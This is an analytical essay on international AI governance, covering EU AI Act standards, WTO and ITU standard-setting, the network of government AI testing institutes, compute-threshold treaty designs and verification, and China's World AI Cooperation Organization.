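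A national body's vote against a draft counts only if the body gives technical reasons. It could object that a face-matching test uses too few photographs of older people, but if it objected only that police should not scan crowds, its vote might not count.

### What a standard can settle

Suppose police scan 50,000 people at a football match, and their software wrongly flags one in every thousand who are not on the watchlist. About 50 innocent people would be flagged. A standard can define this error rate, specify how to measure it and require the maker to publish it, and could even set a maximum. But it cannot establish that stopping 50 innocent people is justified to catch one suspect, or give the police legal authority to scan the crowd.

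EN 18286 is the first European standard written for the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for a quality management system, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. The standard applies across sectors and is mainly for companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement.

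A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to do a good deal of paperwork to meet it. The standard turns Article 17 of the AI Act into procedures, and that article lists thirteen elements. Among other things, the company must:

- assign responsibility to named managers and staff
- document how it collects and prepares its data
- set out how it tests the software before, during and after development
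- monitor the software once customers are using it, and report serious incidents
- keep records that an authority can check

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard also covers human oversight and cybersecurity. The European consumer group ANEC worked on the standard from the beginning.

Legislators, not standards bodies, decided in the AI Act that employers may use software to rank job applicants under certain conditions. They also banned most software that infers employees' emotions at work. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so standards written for it do not have to cover those uses.

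The division is less clear for risk. The Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not say how much risk that is. The legislators have therefore left part of a political decision to unelected people, either the committee, if it puts a number in the standard, or each company, if the standard requires companies to set their own limits.

### How voluntary standards gain legal force

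Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that its method works.

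EN 18286 has been through this process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it on 14 October.

EN 18286 covers only part of what a company has to prove. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Following EN 18286 shows that a maker of hiring software has orderly procedures, but the company will need other standards or its own evidence to show that the software is accurate and secure.

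For some products, standards also determine who checks them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company selling facial-recognition software may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the EU's term for standards it has cited. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. The EU's highest court has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to several of these standards, which the standards bodies had been selling.

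Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their product regulations, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard for an aim such as safety is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

Peru used this rule in 2002 to win a case about sardines. The EU had reserved the name for a European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under it with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". WTO judges found that the EU should have used the standard as a basis for its regulation. They also held that a standard can count as international even if the body did not adopt it by consensus. A country that voted against an ISO standard and lost could therefore still have that standard used against it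 in a trade dispute.

A government that imposed stricter tests on imported medical devices containing AI might have to defend them in this way. The agreement covers goods, so it has little bearing on a chatbot that a foreign company provides online. It also excludes government purchasing. The threat of a challenge has weakened since 2019, because the WTO's appeals body has too few judges to hear cases and a government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it.

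### The late European standards

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date by more than a year. Smith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the size and diversity of the committee, and requirements in the Act that existing international standards did not cover. In 2023, for example, ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, but it is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

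In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If the public enquiry then went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and save any comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends this as balancing speed with inclusiveness. The measures presumably saved time, but if someone found a serious fault during the enquiry, companies might use the faulty version before the next edition corrected it.

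Instead, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) eventually postponed the law's main duties for high-risk systems. It was signed on 8 July, less than four weeks before many of them were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

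Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force could therefore use an older system without the full protections for four years after the original deadline.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. More than forty European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and the missing standards gave them a good argument, because they could hardly prepare to follow standards that did not exist. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so another late standard will not automatically delay the law again.

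### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. The drafts reportedly described uses such as police checks on people in public and monitoring of employees' attendance.

ITU standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. But many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy, often because they lack the staff to write their own. An official who copies such a text into a tender for cameras also copies its assumptions about what the cameras are for. If the text specifies how to store faces but not when to delete them, a supplier can meet the specification without building a way to delete them.

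Critics argued that proposals like these went beyond technical specifications into policy. Mehwish Ansari of the free-speech group Article 19 pointed out that experts on human rights and data protection were largely absent from the ITU's work on them. Western companies, which might have objected for commercial reasons, focused more on other standards bodies.

Classifying a text as technical also affects who examines it. The ITU has a faster approval procedure for technical standards and a slower one for standards with policy or regulatory implications. The slower procedure includes formal consultation of governments, so supporters of a surveillance standard have a reason to present it as purely technical.

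There is a reasonable case for such standards, since common formats let a city replace one supplier's cameras without replacing the whole system, and a government determined to watch its citizens can do so without the ITU's help. The proposals probably mattered most where officials had not yet decided what they wanted, because a list of police uses in a UN agency's document could make those uses look normal before any parliament had debated them.

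### The network of government testing institutes

Government institutes that test advanced AI work faster than standards committees, partly because they do not have to agree on a formal standard. They formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

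The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name also suited governments that had stopped using the word "safety", as Britain and the United States did when they renamed their own institutes earlier that year.

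The members have mostly used their joint tests to study testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that, in an early exercise, speakers of the languages involved found errors in the automated grading of a model's answers.

A larger exercise tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated graders varied by language and type of harm. A model that passes a test in English may therefore fail it in another language, and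 an automated grader may miss the failure.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Because agent testing was still new, the participants focused on methodological problems rather than ranking the models. Australia's page on the exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), lists Britain, Singapore and Japan as the exercise's leaders. The covers of the multilingual and agent reports list every network member as a participant except the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

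Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Developers do not have to follow it. The network's founding mission statement refers to "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance, and the network has no power to demand a model, publish a company's results or stop a release. Britain's institute relies on developers' agreement to test their unreleased models.

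The EU's AI Office can do more because EU law lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It would have these powers without the network, and it cannot transfer them to other members such as Kenya or Japan.

A test method from the network could become compulsory if a standards body adopted it and a law then required it. That could easily take three years through ISO and IEC, by which time the agents the institutes designed the test for would be long out of date.

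## Five proposed AI rules taken through each forum

A forum that suits one AI rule may be useless for another. Consider five proposals:

- A person must control the choice of every military target.
- The police may not use weapons that select people to attack.
- Developers must test frontier models before releasing them.
- Governments must tell other governments about serious AI incidents.
- Training runs, or AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, must stay under a limit that inspectors can check.

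A rule can fail because of a forum's mandate, membership, decision rule or domestic reach, or because nobody can check whether governments comply. Each table cell gives the first problem that would probably stop an effective rule. "Workable" means governments could plausibly adopt a useful version in that forum.

| Rule | CCW | Council of Europe | UN General Assembly | US–China talks | OECD, G7, G20 | Trade and export controls | Standards bodies | New treaty or body |
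|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military targets | One objection blocks it | Outside mandate | Military powers may stay out | Perhaps partly agreed; hard to check | Not binding | Sales only | Cannot decide the rule | Military powers may stay out |
| Ban on police weapons that select people | Outside mandate | Workable, with a security gap | Many governments may not want it | Neither side raises it | Not binding | Sales only | Cannot decide the rule | Workable among willing states |
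| Testing before release | Outside mandate | States choose how to treat companies | United States may stay out | Workable for models on sale | Voluntary | Source-code clauses may obstruct it | Can supply the test | Needs the United States and China |
| Notice of incidents | Outside mandate | United States not bound, China absent | Workable, not binding | Agreed, without criteria | Workable, not binding | Outside mandate | Can supply the form | Workable |
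| Inspected limit on training or automated research | Outside mandate | Excludes most research | United States may stay out | Right members, no agreement | Not binding | Limits buyers, not the seller | Can supply the measure | Needs both powers and inspectors |

### The less obvious entries

The police rule has its best chance in the Council of Europe, although China is not a member and the United States has not ratified the AI convention. Absent states matter less for this rule than for the others. French police never face Chinese police, so they would be no worse off if France banned these weapons and China did not. A government that gives up a weapon for its army, by contrast, has to worry about other armies that still have it.

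The Council's ministers can adopt a new convention by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. Violations would also be fairly easy to detect, since police work in public and their victims can go to court. The main gap would be national security, if the ban copied the exclusion in the current AI convention.

For military targets, the CCW has the right mandate and most of the right members, but a single objection can block the text. Washington and Beijing may already have agreed on part of the rule, if Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit is accurate, but they would struggle to check compliance. Inspectors could count missiles under the 1987 treaty, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. A new treaty would have the same problem. Investigators could ask who approved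 a particular strike, but only if the army kept honest records and let them in.

The United States and China could partly check each other's testing of new models without handing over the models themselves. Each would test its own companies' models and share the results. Once a model was on sale, the other government could buy access and repeat the tests. This would expose a careless or dishonest tester, but only after release. It would not work for models that a developer keeps for its own use.

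Notice of incidents is workable in the most forums because it requires little of governments. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they took only five months to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. A country may still hide an incident, but people in other countries will often find out if it affects them. The convention makes notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, a limit that AI negotiators will recognise.

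A limit on training runs is much harder to check, because inspectors must first find the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the checks in eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the limit falls. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located facilities holding only 15% of them. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies would presumably do better.

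Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A much smaller site could break some of the proposed limits. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would perform about 3.2 × 10^21 in three months, so about 320 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in that time. To find a site about one-thirtieth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, electricity use and informers.

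Automated AI research is harder still to inspect, because software improving an AI model can run on the same chips as software answering customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban some research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but interviews with them will reveal less as AI systems take over the work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

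### Designs for a new treaty

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid framework convention. It would set general duties for most of the subject, and detailed duties with ways to check compliance wherever governments already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed this pattern, regulating shipments in detail and leaving liability for damage to a later protocol.

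The later protocols are the weak point of framework conventions. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The ozone protocol, by contrast, took effect only four months after its convention. Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer access to markets as a reward for compliance. The list would help to set an agenda, but it could not make governments agree. The CCW's parties, for example, had a deadline in 2026 and extended the talks.

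Other designs tie the duties to a compute threshold, a set number of calculations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes mandatory audits of every model above a threshold and of its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The existing network has no such power and does not include China. The proposals the paper reviews set their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

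A conditional treaty must also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. In the same review, the researcher Luca Righetti favours tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. An unclear result would probably let development continue under Righetti's approach, but would stop it under Miotti and Wasil's. Since current tests cannot certify a model as safe, the choice between these approaches may affect developers more than the threshold does.

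The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is the strictest of these designs. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any group of more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The estimate it uses is a reduction of about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval.

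A limit also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when it should end because it had achieved its purpose. Finke suggests a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A government could leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which would give the others some time to respond, since four months is about the fastest a company has built a frontier data centre.

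Companies could also act without a treaty. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI asked rival developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as their safeguards improved. Such an agreement would not need ratification, but each company would have a strong reason to leave once it thought a rival was cheating.

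### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Most of these designs exist only on paper, but China has begun to set up an organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

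Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. Members first seek consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. Two thirds of all members must be present. If all 38 founders joined, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of them, fewer than half of the membership, could then take a decision. Companies and individuals may help fund the organisation if its council approves, so members will have to watch for donors who expect something in return.

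Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes the rule on military targets. Its tasks include aligning technical standards and sharing good practice, so members could adopt a common test or a form for reporting incidents. Magliveras thinks they might even produce binding guidelines. But none of the tasks he lists involves inspection, and a limit on training would fit poorly with the aim of making AI more widely available. The United States has not joined, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would not cover many of the most capable ones.

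Villalobos and Maas had feared that AI rules would split into two sets, one formed around the United States and its allies and the other, led by China, around developing countries. WAICO makes this split more likely. But any state may join WAICO, and membership doesn't bar states from joining other agreements.

### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether a single institution should govern AI. Separate bodies can make rules that contradict each other, which a central body can prevent. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its parties took almost three decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to attend, which helps poor countries and campaign groups, who cannot send experts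 to a dozen sets of meetings.

Large institutions, however, take a long time to agree. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although companies and governments with large budgets can lobby several bodies too. If the body proves ineffective, its existence may discourage anyone from creating a better one.

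Cihon and colleagues also expect a central body to have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement minimized legal duties so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States left anyway, and the other parties kept the weaker agreement.

The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, favours cooperation in one domain at a time rather than a comprehensive deal. Villalobos and Maas prefer a single treaty system, partly because the same models have many uses.

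One possible compromise is to split the five rules among separate agreements. Testing, incident notices and training limits concern the same companies, chips and models, so a single technical body could handle them with one group of inspectors. A police ban needs neither those inspectors nor the same members. If the ban were in the same treaty as a training limit, governments whose consent was essential for the limit could demand that the others drop the ban. Military targeting would also be easier to negotiate separately, but the technical body should be able to follow a model from civilian to military use, so that nobody can escape the training limit by calling a training run military.

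### Limits that return with a new mandate

The founders of a new forum could give it authority over armies, police and companies alike, because it would not inherit the Council of Europe's ban on defence matters or the CCW's focus on armed conflict. Recent founders have chosen a narrower scope, as governments that wanted to keep military AI out of the older forums also wanted to keep it out of the new ones. The UN's AI panel and WAICO were set up a year apart under very different sponsors, and both are limited to non-military AI.

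The veto can also return, because states have to agree on the voting rule before they can vote. The United States insisted on consensus before it would support the arms trade talks, and the organisers accepted. A government in that position has the most influence over the rules when its participation matters most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows for this by putting the United States and China on a two-member executive council, since presumably neither would accept a council that could overrule it. The council could later add other powerful states.

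Organisers can avoid this by admitting only governments that already share their aim, as Canada did for landmines. This works for a police ban but fails for a limit on training runs, because it would exclude the governments with the largest data centres.

A new organisation's main advantage would be in checking compliance. It could have its own inspectors, a laboratory for testing models and rules for protecting companies' secrets, none of which the G20 or the CCW has. Members would still need national laws to let the inspectors into private buildings, as they do for chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the checks are technically feasible, not the legal and commercial objections, which could easily take up most of the negotiations.

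### Whether governments' interests explain the result

Forums may seem not to matter much, because governments that want no limits choose a weak forum or weaken a strong one. The forum would then only reflect what those governments already wanted.

Nuclear history provides some of the best evidence for this view. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Moscow also objected to losing the Security Council veto over punishing violators. A better forum would hardly have overcome these objections. Two decades later, both countries could destroy each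 other and wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb, so they supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

AI diplomacy has similar cases. For example, the United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the G7 lost interest in dangerous capabilities, though neither forum had changed its rules or members.

But governments' interests do not explain every outcome. The Arms Trade Treaty failed when it needed consensus and passed by vote five days later, although those interests had not changed. And no one in 2022 chose the 1949 rule that helped keep defence out of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

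Suppose the United States objects to a proposed cap on training runs. In a consensus forum, the other governments would have to raise the cap for everyone until the United States accepted it. In a voting forum, they could keep the lower cap, and the United States could stay out of the agreement. Either way, American companies would not be held to a lower cap than their government was willing to accept.

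The choice still matters to everyone else, because the lower cap would really limit developers in the participating countries, and their governments could jointly refuse to buy models that exceeded it. They could also pressure the US government, but how much would depend on what they control, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Moving the talks to another city or changing the voting rule would not give them more to bargain with.

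Even a government that joins may not comply. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would face few material consequences for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may be enough to secure incident notices, but it seems weak for a limit that a government believes is making it lose the lead in AI. Some researchers propose that the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any party could shut down a cheater's chips. This would change compliance more than any voting rule could, but a government that feared having its chips shut down would have an obvious reason not to sign.

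Interests can also change during negotiations. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. If public opinion or a serious accident changed Washington's position, governments that already had a draft, a suitable mandate and trained inspectors could act within months, while the others would first have to agree on a forum.

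### Combining forums

The United States and China could agree on rules first and then invite others to join. This would bring in the most important developers at the start and give only two countries a veto. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates in its draft that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

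This sequence would fail if other countries refused to join in time. Governments dislike signing rules they had no part in writing. According to Villalobos and Maas, this is partly why India has never joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and why Brazil waited until 2022. Other countries might see a US–China cap much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way for the leaders to stay ahead. Guterres said of AI at the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two powers could offer new members a vote on later changes, along with access to chips or approved models. They would have to make the offer early, since a country that already had its own frontier developer would want much more.

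A club can also agree on principles that a larger group then turns into a treaty. The OECD's definition of AI reached the Council of Europe's convention this way, and the Manchester Compact could do the same for incident reports. Clubs are also useful when a proposal is stuck. After the G7 rejected a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI in 2019, Canada and France took it to the OECD.

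The risk comes when governments try to turn the principles into binding duties, because each may claim that its existing laws already satisfy the general wording it endorsed. Broader support for the principles also puts more governments in a position to weaken the treaty. Britain could reduce this risk by asking supporters of the Compact to commit now to a date for treaty talks and to a voting rule. Some would refuse, and it would be better to know which ones before drafting began.

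A treaty could also require developers to test each frontier model by "the current edition" of a technical standard, so that engineers could improve the test without a new round of ratification. Governments would decide who must test and what happens after a bad result, and the standards body would decide how the test is done.

The combination fails if the standard arrives late or if the engineers make the political decision. The EU has already had to postpone duties partly because its standards were not ready. Delay would be a bigger problem for compute thresholds. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think governments may need to revise these every couple of months, while a project at ISO and IEC can take three years. A treaty should therefore have its own technical staff set the threshold, subject to a vote by members, and use outside standards for slower matters such as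 security and record-keeping. It should also include a simple test that applies until the standard is ready, because otherwise developers will have a reason to prolong the committee's work.
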